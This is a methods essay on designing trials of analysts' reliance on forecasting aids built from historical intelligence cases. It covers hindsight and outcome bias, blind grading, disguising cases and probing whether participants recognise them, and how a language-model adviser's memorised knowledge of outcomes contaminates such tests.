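Two meta-analyses found an average effect well below the most-quoted Gurkha result. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 65 per cent of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it. With no bias, the figure would be 50 per cent. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which is an effect of nearly the same size.

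Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect of knowing the outcome small. They estimated that it might change the decisions of between 0 and 27 per cent of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, which is mildly reassuring for a test built from real cases.

Even so, an effect of this size is large enough to matter in a reliance trial. An aid might improve participants' judgments by only a few percentage points, and a difference between groups in how many people knew the outcome could hide that improvement or create a false one.

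Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues report a successful replication with 890 participants. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, the average effect was 0.60, larger than in either meta-analysis. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that the same team replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants and found an average effect of 0.40.

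By contrast, Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew an ending and those who did not. All their comparisons pooled together showed a small effect of 0.12, and they concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. FORRT lists a second failure, by Pinto (2024), but its title and stated result are so similar that it may come from the same project. The many earlier studies make it likely that the bias exists, but a researcher can't assume that it will add a fixed number of points.

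### Which remedies help

Warning people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. Heuer's article describes a group that was told about the earlier experiments and instructed to compensate for the bias, but could not. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff looks back on the research since his first article and concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". He thinks helping people reconstruct how things looked before they knew the outcome might work better.

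The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias, which Tetlock and Mellers mention, is to have people explain how events could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some had to give a reason why each of several possible diagnoses might have been right before estimating the probabilities they would have given without knowing the answer. According to Roese and Vohs, this reduced the bias but did not remove it. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), part of a report on improving US intelligence analysis, recommends a similar exercise for analysts. It notes that people readily find reasons for the explanation they favour, but can also find reasons against it if required to.

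Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In several studies, people who tried to think of ten ways things might have gone differently found it hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. People asked for only two showed less bias. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three.

A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues was less encouraging, since studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. That comparison seems to combine different kinds of remedy, so it could have missed one that works. The result is still a good reason to use the exercise in addition to keeping graders ignorant of the outcome, rather than instead of it.

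Heuer proposed a quicker check, in which overseers ask themselves whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would also have seemed predictable from the information available. Someone deciding the correct answer for the Cuban item could imagine that the October photographs had shown only anti-aircraft missiles, then ask whether that result would have looked obvious from the file. If so, the file probably doesn't point strongly either way.

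In 1974 Fischhoff also suggested lowering the perceived likelihood of everything that happened by some standard amount. This is useful for finding fragile answer keys, but it would be a poor way to correct them because the size of the bias varied so much in his experiments. Suppose someone who knows that an attack took place says the file made it 60 per cent likely. Halving the odds lowers this to about 43 per cent, which changes the evidence key from "yes" to "no". The builder should grade such an item as contested unless someone who doesn't know the outcome also supports "yes".

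### Outcome bias in grading

Even a grader who judges correctly how likely an event was can show outcome bias, by marking a decision down because it ended badly.

In five experiments reported in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles, giving them the same information that the decision maker had. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man, although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient survived than when he died. When asked, students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still depended on them. The students had been told the death rate, so they could judge the physician unfairly without misjudging the risk.

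Graders of a reliance trial could easily do the same. Two participants might read the Cuban file of 19 September. One writes that the arrival of medium-range missiles is unlikely but possible, because Moscow has been cautious in earlier crises and no photograph shows any. The other writes that the Soviets always do the worst thing available. The second participant's answer is right under the outcome key and should get credit there. But a grader who knows about the missiles may also give that participant higher marks for reasoning, even though the first used the evidence much better.

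The same problem affects judgments about reliance. If the first participant rejects the aid's correct advice, a grader may call her stubborn, but the grader might have praised the same explanation as independent if the advice had been wrong.

### Blind grading and early records

Fischhoff proposed a remedy after a 1974 scandal in Oregon. A prison warden had given an overnight pass to a model prisoner serving a life sentence. The man ran away, and a newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff suggested disguising the case, sending it to other wardens and asking whether they would have issued the pass. If they would have, the first warden deserved a more sympathetic hearing. Fischhoff did not test the idea, but it avoids having to undo the effects of what graders already know.

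A trial needs this kind of blind grading wherever someone uses judgment. A clerk can compare a "yes" with the outcome key whatever the clerk knows, because the comparison takes no judgment. The people who write the evidence key or mark participants' reasons should not know the outcome. Those marking reasons should also not know whether the aid's advice was right or whether the participant's final answer matched the key. The researcher can give them the case file, the participant's explanation, and a marking guide finalized before the trial.

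Graders who don't know the outcome are easiest to find for an obscure case. Such a case also lets the researcher measure outcome bias directly by copying Fischhoff's design. Three groups of graders mark the same explanations. The first group reads that the attack took place, the second reads that it did not, and the third reads no ending. If the marks differ systematically between the groups, the ending is influencing the graders, and the researcher should use only the third group's marks. Anyone who read a false ending should be told the truth afterwards.

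For Cuba, Israel and Iraq, where almost every qualified grader will know the outcome, the researcher can write pairs of explanations that use the evidence equally well but reach opposite conclusions, and mix them in with the real ones. If graders give an average of 7 out of 10 to the explanations that reach the historically correct answer and 5 to the others, the two-point gap roughly measures how much knowing the outcome affects their marks. If the researcher can't reduce that gap, the main results should exclude marks for reasoning on that case.

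Participants should also record their final judgment, and their reasons for it, before learning anything about the outcome. The software should timestamp each answer and prevent later changes. Any question about how surprising the advice was, or how much it helped, also has to come before the outcome is revealed.

Withholding feedback makes it harder for people to learn. The National Research Council points out that experts whose confidence matches their accuracy, such as weather forecasters, get plenty of prompt, clear feedback. Analysts who give several hours to a trial will also reasonably want to know how they did. The researcher can tell them once they have answered every item, and should show each outcome next to what they originally wrote, since they may remember having been closer to the right answer.

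## Detecting and preventing recognition of the case

Blind grading hides the outcome from graders, but a participant may still identify the case and answer from memory.

### What recognition does to the numbers

Suppose 100 participants get wrong advice on an item. Thirty of them recognize the case and never follow the advice. Of the other 70, 28 (40 per cent) follow it. The observed rate of over-reliance is therefore 28 per cent rather than 40 per cent, and an agency would think its analysts more careful than they are.

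Recognition also makes real differences look smaller. If 30 per cent of participants recognize the case and training cuts the rate among the others from 40 to 30 per cent, the observed rate falls from 28 to 21 per cent, so a 10-point improvement looks like 7. Recognition can also create a false difference between groups. If 10 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another recognize the case, the observed rates are 36 and 20 per cent, even though the rate among those who don't recognize it is 40 per cent in both groups.

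The distortion gets worse if the researcher counts only participants whose first judgment disagreed with the advice, although this is otherwise the better measure. All 30 who recognize the case start with the right answer, so when the advice is wrong they are all counted, and none of them switches. If half of the other 70 also start with the right answer and 40 per cent of those 35 switch, the measured rate of over-reliance is 14 out of 65, or about 22 per cent. When the advice is right, the 30 agree with it and are not counted, so the measured rate of under-reliance is correct, though based on fewer people.

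All this assumes that people who recognize the case also know the answer to the item. Anyone who recognizes Cuba will remember the missiles, but most won't know how many Soviet troops were there.

### Obscure cases

Recognition can be rare when cases are obscure. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended or would end, including a nurses' pay dispute and a country's threat to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The descriptions were at most two pages long, and the researchers disguised some of the conflicts that were already over, where they thought it necessary. They also asked the experts whether they recognized the conflicts. Experts correctly identified a conflict eight times, and the researchers dropped those responses, leaving 203 forecasts. If each identification led them to drop one forecast, the recognition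 rate was about 4 per cent.

That count covers only people who admitted recognizing a conflict and got it right. But few others seem to have known the endings, since experts who used no special method forecast correctly 32 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing.

Armstrong also disguised the organizations in five role-playing exercises based on recent events so that the players would not recognize them, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Few intelligence cases are as little known as a nurses' pay dispute and also have enough declassified papers to fill a file, so a test builder will often have to disguise a better-known case.

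### Carter Racing as a model

The well-known teaching exercise "Carter Racing" disguises the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as a decision about whether a team should enter a motor race. Challenger broke apart on a cold day in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the cold might stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working.

*The Power of Noticing*, a book based on an executive class in decision-making, credits a racing exercise of this kind to Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) appears to be a later version with new names. In the exercise, a racing team's engine has failed in 7 of 24 races. The engine mechanic suspects that cold weather damages a gasket, a seal inside the engine. The chief mechanic disagrees, because the failures are spread across the whole range of race temperatures, from 53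 to 82 degrees Fahrenheit. It is now 40 degrees, the owners have an hour to decide whether to race, and their sponsors will be watching on national television.

The exercise replaces the rocket with a car but keeps the reasoning problem. A careful reader should notice that she can't tell whether cold matters from the failures alone, and that she also needs the number of races without a failure at each temperature. She should also notice that the team has never raced in weather this cold.

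People do seem to miss the parallel between the Carter Racing exercise and Challenger. In the blog post *Carter Racing* (2009), a participant remembers that the whole room went silent on learning what the real event was. A former student in the forum thread *Carter Racing Exercise?* remembers hearing about Challenger only after making the decision. But neither writer says how many people had guessed, and someone who had guessed may have kept quiet. People can also know the answer from earlier exposure to the exercise. A commenter under the blog post says their class had done it the year before. A researcher who borrows a popular disguise should therefore ask whether participants know the exercise as well as the event.

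The exercise is a better model for hiding a case than for writing an answer key. The race has no outcome of its own, so the "right" answer depends on how closely the race resembles the launch. By the exercise's figures, withdrawing would leave the team about $42,500 in debt. The team would lose sponsors if another engine failed, but no one expects a failure to kill seven people. The team could therefore sensibly race at a risk of engine failure that would never justify a launch. A disguised intelligence case should keep the real events under false names, so that the outcome key still applies. Its questions should be about what is true rather than what someone ought to do.

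Disguising a case can also change how much weight a warning deserves. In the second part of the exercise, Brittain and Sitkin describe the worried mechanic as a "gas station mechanic" with permanently blackened fingernails. The warnings about the shuttle's seals came from engineers at the company that made the boosters, so a reader has less reason to defer to the mechanic than NASA had to defer to the engineers. A builder would make the same change by describing Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Egypt's president, as "a source in the capital".

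### Disguising a historical file

The builder of a disguised case has to replace the names of ships, newspapers, ministries and weapons as well as countries, and use the same substitutes throughout. Even then, readers may recognize the case from the events. Hermann and Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, gave students masked versions of diplomatic messages from 1914 and left out explicit geography. Omitting geography would not work for the Cuban missile crisis, where medium-range missiles mattered because the island was so close to the United States. That crisis may be impossible to disguise well, because mentioning the short distance will remind most readers of Cuba, while omitting it will leave out half the problem.

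Adding the same number of days to every date hides the year and keeps the intervals between documents. But a file from 1962 depends on film that someone had to fly home and develop, and on agents who wrote in secret ink. If the builder moves it to 2015, participants will wonder why no satellite photographed the sites, so removing the year is usually safer than inventing one.

The builder can leave the documents that people are most likely to remember out of the file, but a document is often famous because it was important. Omitting the aluminium tubes, for example, would take one of the best items out of the Iraq file. Paraphrasing a memorable phrase does less damage than removing the document. Someone who knows Guevara's remark about the buckle in the belt may not recognize a plain statement that Cuba would soon complete a ring of bases.

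Leaving out information can help prevent participants from recognizing a case. Six of the nine messengers who carried notes between players in the 1914 simulation reported a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann suggest that the messengers noticed it because they saw more of the overall situation than the players did.

Before the trial, the builder should give the disguised file to a few people like the intended participants and ask them to name the case and say which details gave it away. After changing those details, the builder needs to test the file on new readers, since the first group now knows the case. Even if none of 20 readers recognizes the case, the true recognition rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. A language model may also recognize a case that human readers do not.

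### What a country's name is worth as evidence

*Ending Civil War in the Classroom* (2010) describes a teaching simulation set in Brynania, an invented country in an otherwise real world. Students are less likely to feel bound by historical precedent because the country is fictitious, while the real setting still limits what outside powers can do. That freedom is useful in a class on peacebuilding, but intelligence analysts use precedent as evidence. American analysts, for example, based much of their case against expecting missiles in Cuba on Moscow's past behavior.

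Removing the country's name from a case can change which answer the evidence supports. Suppose the country's record of caution puts the odds at 4 to 1 against a missile deployment, and the reports in the file are three times as likely if missiles are coming as if they are not. The odds become 4 to 3 against, or about a 43 per cent chance of missiles. A participant who reads the same reports about an unnamed country might start from even odds and reach 3 to 1 in favour, or 75 per cent. The outcome key, which records what happened, is the same for both versions, but the evidence key, which records what the file supports, changes from "no" to "yes". If the aid advises "no", a test builder who keeps the old evidence key will mark the participant as under-relying on good advice even though she read her file correctly.

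The builder can restore some of the record in neutral words, such as "As far as analysts know, this power has never stationed such missiles outside its own territory." In the Cuba case, the qualifier "as far as analysts know" is essential because the Soviet Union had once stationed such missiles in East Germany. But each addition makes the case easier to recognize. A full account of Iraq's record, with chemical attacks, a lost war and years of deceiving inspectors, would identify the country as clearly as its name.

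Experts can help show how much the disguise has changed the case. The builder randomly assigns them to three groups, which judge the named file, the disguised file, or a disguised file with the country's record restored. Each expert gives a percentage and lists the facts that mattered most. If the percentages average 43 for the named file, 75 for the disguised file and 47 for the restored file, the builder should use the restored file, provided that readers still don't recognize the case.

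The groups can't be too small. If individual answers typically vary by about 20 points around the average, a 10-point gap between two groups of 20 experts could easily be due to chance, but the same gap between two groups of 60 probably would not be.

The check has a more serious problem when the case is famous, because experts who read the named Cuban file know that the missiles came. Hindsight would raise their estimates, while the Soviet record of caution would lower them. These effects could cancel out, so the named and disguised files might get the same average estimate even though the disguise had removed important evidence. The check works properly only with experts who don't know the outcome, which again favours obscure cases. For Cuba, the builder should write a new evidence key from the disguised file rather than assume that the old one still applies.

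### A recognition probe

Some participants will recognize a disguised case, so the researcher also needs to find out who did. Cheikes and colleagues asked about prior knowledge in their final questionnaire, but a participant can know a good deal about an event without realizing that she is reading about it.

Hermann and Hermann came closer to asking about recognition itself, but they acknowledged problems with their method. Their questionnaire listed historical events and asked players how closely the simulation resembled each one. Most players ticked several events, so the researchers couldn't tell how much more the simulation resembled 1914 than, for example, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. They hadn't asked when players noticed the likeness, and a messenger had apparently suggested it to several players near the end of one run. They thought an open question might have produced fewer mentions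 of the First World War.

A reliance trial can avoid these problems by asking a few questions after the final judgment. Asking earlier would encourage participants to try to identify the real case. The software should lock each answer before showing the next question.

1. "Did this file make you think of any real event? If so, which one?" The participant types an answer without seeing a list.
2. "Do you think the file describes that event, or does it only resemble it?"
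3. "When did you first think so?" The choices are before the first judgment, after it but before seeing the advice, after seeing the advice, and only when answering these questions.
4. "How confident are you, from 0 to 100 per cent, that this is the event?"
5. "What do you remember about how it ended?" The participant also says whether she has seen this exercise before.
6. "Which of these events, if any, is the file about?" The list contains the real case, several decoys and "none of these".

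The second question matters because thinking of similar cases is a legitimate way to make a forecast. In Green and Armstrong's study, forecasts derived from experts' own lists of similar conflicts were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided judgment. A participant who writes "this reminds me of Cuba, but it could be anywhere" may be reasoning well, whereas one who is certain that the case is Cuba may just be remembering what happened there.

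Good decoys are events that a reader might honestly suspect. Hermann and Hermann took theirs from events that high school students had mentioned when trying out the material, and a builder can use pilot readers' wrong guesses in the same way. For Cuba, one decoy might be the Soviet deployment of air defences to Egypt in 1970. The list should also include an invented crisis with a plausible name, because anyone who claims to have recognized it is guessing or trying to look well informed.

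People tend to guess famous names, so the researcher should show the same list to people who have read an unrelated file. If 31 of 100 readers of the Cuban file choose Cuba, but so do 5 of 100 readers of the other file, some of the 31 were probably guessing too, and the number who recognized the case is closer to 27.

Answers about timing are less trustworthy than the others, since people misremember what they used to think. Researchers can partly check these answers against the reasons participants wrote with their first judgments. If someone says she recognized Cuba at once but her first answer was "no missiles", she probably recognized it later or didn't trust her guess.

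### Whether to exclude people who recognize the case

Green and Armstrong removed the responses of experts who had identified a conflict, but there were so few that this could hardly have affected the results. But if 30 per cent of participants recognize an intelligence case, excluding them changes the makeup of the sample, because the people most likely to recognize the case are those who have read most about intelligence.

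Suppose the 100 participants are 40 senior analysts and 60 junior ones. If none recognized the case, 25 per cent of the seniors and 50 per cent of the juniors would follow the wrong advice, which makes 40 per cent overall. But 24 seniors and 6 juniors do recognize it.

| | Senior | Junior | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Recognize the case | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Left after exclusion | 16 | 54 | 70 |
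| Of those left, follow the wrong advice | 4 (25%) | 27 (50%) | 31 (44%) |

Keeping everyone gives a rate of 31 per cent, which is too low, and excluding those who recognized the case gives 44 per cent, which is too high. The researcher can recover the correct rate of 40 per cent by calculating separate rates for seniors and juniors and weighting them by the number recruited in each group. But this works only if the 16 remaining seniors behave as the 24 excluded seniors would have if they had not recognized the case, which is doubtful because the 24 are probably better read.

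It is better to exclude responses to recognized cases than to exclude the people who recognize them. If every participant works on several cases, an analyst who recognizes Cuba can still contribute results from a less famous one. The researcher should also analyse the excluded responses separately. They can't be used to measure reliance on uncertain advice, but they can show whether people who recognize a case always reject wrong advice. Those who follow it may have doubted their recognition or forgotten the answer.

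The researcher has to fix the exclusion rule before the trial. A reasonable rule excludes from the main result any response from a participant who named the right case in answer to the open question and had thought of it before seeing the advice. The researcher can then repeat the calculation with everyone included, and again without anyone who even suspected which case it was. This last calculation should also exclude people who were confident of the wrong case, because they too may have been answering from memory.

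The exclusion rule covers only recognition that occurs before the advice appears, because the advice can reveal the case. Suppose one group gets only a "no" and another gets a paragraph of reasons that makes many of its best-read members think of Cuba. Excluding everyone who recognized the case would remove those analysts from the second group only, so the two groups would no longer be comparable. If the probe shows that one script prompts more recognition than the other, the researcher should rewrite that script and repeat the comparison with new participants.

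## When the adviser is a language model that knows the outcome

The adviser can recognize a case too. Suppose the experimenter gives a current language model the Cuban file of 19 September 1962 and asks whether Soviet medium-range missiles will be on the island a month later. Its training text almost certainly included many accounts of the crisis, so the model will probably answer "yes", and participants who follow it will be right. But an agency can learn very little from this about what the model would advise in a crisis whose outcome nobody has written about yet.

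Over-reliance can occur only when advice is wrong, and a model that can recall what happened in Cuba, Israel and Iraq will seldom give wrong advice on the main items. The trial would therefore have few chances to observe over-reliance. The model's reasons may also be unrealistic. Given 40 reports, for example, it may pick the two that historians later made famous. Participants would then see a stronger case for the right answer than an adviser without hindsight could have made, and they might follow the model's advice more readily than they would in their daily work.

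### Why a right answer proves so little

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends, which is separate from the cut-off date of a case. If the training cutoff is later than the outcome, a right answer could come from either reasoning or recall. Researchers call this problem look-ahead bias or temporal leakage. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that the model's answers alone can't distinguish reasoning from recall. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model can't recall the outcome, since it may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know it.

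Even partial recall can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of the forecast it would make without any leak and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The weight on the outcome is w. Without a leak, the model would put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 20 per cent. Its Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, would be 0.64, where lower is better. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 60 per cent, which changes the advice from "no" to "yes", and the score falls by three-quarters to 0.16.

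Recall makes much less difference when the outcome is unsurprising. If the model puts the chance of a Soviet submarine base at 10 per cent and none appears, its score is already 0.01, so recall can improve it very little. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage matters most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well. Famous intelligence failures meet both conditions. Their formula assumes that leaked information always moves the model's estimate towards the truth, which may not hold for a case with many inaccurate histories.

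A builder who uses a language model to prepare the file faces the same problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider simple extraction, such as copying out names or figures, usually safe, but judging which reports are relevant or important is not, because the model's answer may depend on what happened later. They also found traces of later economic outcomes in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Kern and colleagues used embeddings to find unusual cables, so their study may contain some hindsight too.

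### Telling a model to ignore the outcome

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "Use only what was known on 19 September 1962." *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, because human forecasters did (average Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243).

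The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets overall. It closed 91 per cent on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would be a problem for studies that use Cuba as a case.

Some of the remaining gap may not be recall, because a model also has more legitimate background knowledge about the period before its training cutoff than about the period after it. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

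Li and colleagues have a better argument, based on timing. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its training cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the models' background knowledge were only becoming outdated, their scores should have worsened more gradually. However, Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in leading models and found only one clear case, so it is unsettled how much models recall about recent events. Neither result is a reason to think that a model wouldn't know the outcome of an event that people have been writing about for more than sixty years.

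Lopez-Lira and colleagues found an even clearer failure when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5 per cent in particular quarters. The model was right for 97.6 per cent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of those after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent figure can cover only a handful of quarters, but 98 per cent is far too high for the model to have been forecasting.

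*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives a somewhat more hopeful account of such instructions, reporting both potential and limits. A question in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) shows how a later fact can affect an answer. If asked what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019, a model should answer 2020, but it may answer 2021, when the postponed Games took place.

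Reading the model's reasons is not enough to catch this, because a model can give plausible reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step and checked the explanations for references to anything after the imposed date. Models trained for reasoning had slightly cleaner explanations than the others (98.8 per cent against 98.2 per cent) but a larger gap in their scores (0.097 against 0.067).

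*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting an explanation into single claims and establishing when each could have been known. A builder can do this with the register of documents by requiring every factual claim in the advice to cite something in the case file. This catches a fact from 1963, but it can miss cases where the model's knowledge of the outcome guides which reports it emphasizes.

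### Removing the names

In 2023, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* simulated the world wars with language models playing the countries. It renamed the countries and altered minor facts so that the models would not simply replay history. More recent tests show that current models can often recognize the real events despite such changes.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of company earnings calls with names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from one transcript full of phrases about production delays and order backlogs. It identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call and in more than 85 per cent of calls from the seven largest technology firms they tested.

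A procedure called entity neutering has had better results. One model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, repeating this until a second model can't name the company. According to an abstract of William Mullins's talk at the University of Chile, models identified the companies in more than 500,000 neutered news articles no more often than by chance. Where they failed to identify the company, the original and neutered articles received the same rating as good or bad news more than 90 per cent of the time.

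Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked their transcripts in the same way, so the different results probably have more to do with the texts. They tested long documents about very famous companies, whereas most of the news articles were presumably shorter and about less famous ones. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) reports strong recall of well-known stocks but nearly random predictions for obscure companies. A file of 40 reports on the Cuban missile crisis is much more like an Apple transcript than a short article about a minor company.

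Automatic tools also miss some names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) estimates that its software left 10 to 13 per cent of names and similar identifiers in place, and notes that a description can identify someone even when the name is gone. In a case file, "the president's son-in-law, who sells documents to the enemy" would identify Ashraf Marwan to most models.

Heavier masking also removes legitimate evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly better from original texts than from anonymized ones. The difference came from losing informative numbers and the identities of the people and organizations involved, not from look-ahead bias. Human readers lose evidence in the same way when a disguised file no longer shows which country has a record of caution. A drop in a model's accuracy after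 the builder removes the names therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model had been relying on memory.

### Two checks on a live adviser

The first check is to ask the model to identify the disguised case's event, year and ending. The builder should ask more than once, and in a separate session so that the questions can't affect the advice. *SocietyBench* (2026), a forecasting test based on five disguised events, has three models try to recover the real event and period from each text. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, gives models the opening of a scenario, compares their continuation with the historical record, and discards scenarios that a model clearly recalls.

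The builder should also ask the model the item's question with only the real place and date. If a model can answer correctly from those alone whether Israel breached Egypt's forward lines within a week in June 1967, it doesn't need the file to give good advice. Failing these tests is strong evidence that the model recalls the outcome, but a model that passes might still produce the answer if the question were worded differently.

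The second check is to alter decisive evidence and see whether the model's answer changes. A good candidate is the aluminium tubes in the Iraqi case, which match Iraq's declared rocket tubes in the real file. The builder makes a second version of the file in which the tubes' dimensions and alloy match a known centrifuge design, and changes every other document that mentions them. A model working from this version should lean towards centrifuges, whereas one relying on memory will keep answering "rockets".

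The size of the change matters too. Suppose the rest of the file leaves the odds even, and the original report is three times as likely if the tubes are for rockets as if they are for centrifuges. A careful reader would put the chance of rockets at 75 per cent. If the altered report favours centrifuges by the same ratio, the chance falls to 25 per cent. A model whose estimate falls only from 90 to 85 per cent is hardly using the report.

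But a model's answer may change for the wrong reason. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which altering financial statements reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance, and the researchers suspected the models had been relying on memorized data. The altered figures might have stopped the models from recognizing the company. The builder should therefore also change names while leaving the facts alone. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) did this with court opinions, replacing case names and citations with plausible invented ones.

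| Change to the file | If the model works from the file | If the model works from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence altered, names kept | Answer should change | Answer may stay the same |
| Names replaced, evidence kept | Answer should stay much the same | Answer may change |

The second row assumes that the names were not themselves important evidence. Participants should never see the altered files, because they describe events that did not happen and so have no outcome key.

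### A war that the models had not read about

Another solution is to use an event that happened after the model was trained. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this with the conflict that began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would retaliate. They report that the war began after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested.

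At each point, the models received articles that 12 news outlets had published before then. The collection grew from 158 articles at the first point to 1,787 at the last, and when it became too long, the software dropped the oldest articles. The researchers didn't summarize the articles or select among them, so the repetition and contradictions remained. Each model answered each question separately and gave a probability.

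This deals with training leakage much better than an instruction to forget, but later information can still get in through the file. The paper quotes an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a point dated 28 February, that treats "the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei" as Iran's supreme leader as a fact, but the paper's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. A news site may have updated an article after publishing it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes this problem and reports later information in pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned despite date limits. A live adviser in a trial should therefore have no web access, and the builder should save copies of articles on the day they appear.

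Developers' stated training cutoffs are not fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date as the safe limit, provided the developer's instructions to the model have not been updated since. This protection is temporary, because a model released next year may have been trained on histories of a war that was absent from the training data of this year's models.

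The main drawback of using intelligence cases more recent than the model is that governments rarely declassify papers so soon. A file on a recent war consists mostly of news, so it can't show how analysts handle agent reports or intercepts. A partial solution is to ask a question about an old case whose answer became public only after the model's release. For a model released before 1992, one such question would have been whether nuclear warheads were in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis.

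Recent events can also provide realistic wrong advice for other trials. On 27 February, some models in the study by Li, Li and Zhou weighed reports of progress in talks between the United States and Iran heavily. GPT-5.4's reasoning was that President Trump seemed to want leverage rather than war. The strikes began the next day. This was a genuine error by a working system, and a scriptwriter could adapt the reasoning to another crisis.

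### Models trained only on earlier text

A date-limited model is one whose training text stops before the events in question. Any examples used to teach it to answer questions must also predate those events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. They taught it to follow instructions using answers built almost entirely from words in those texts.

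The resulting model, TypewriterLM, has limited abilities. Its better version gave fully correct answers, including the year, to 6.2 per cent of questions about historical events before its training cutoff. Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, did so for 34.5 per cent. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent, little better than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, scored 51.6 per cent. TypewriterLM can also process only about 8,000 tokens at once, which is probably too few for a case file of 40 reports.

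Measured leaks were small. Even by a lenient standard, no model recalled more than 0.9 per cent of events after its training cutoff. But Talkie could name the US president in 1936, and TypewriterLM had picked up the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the second leak to a long-running publication that its library had dated by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. The measurements may have missed some leaks, because a model that recalls few of the events before its cutoff may also fail to recall later ones that were in its training text.

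No model that these researchers describe is a good fit for all three of the historical cases:

- **Cuba, 1962.** StoriesLM is a family of models with training cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, so a version that stops before 1962 would have the right knowledge. But these are small models of a type designed to fill in missing words, so they can't write an adviser's argument. The Ranke-4B models are larger, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives their latest training cutoff as 1946.
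- **Israel, 1973.** The nearest earlier version of StoriesLM is ten years out of date.
- **Iraq, 2002.** *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, which has a new version for each year from about 2000. A version that stops at the end of 2001 would know about the earlier inspections but not the invasion. The file could supply the news of 2002.

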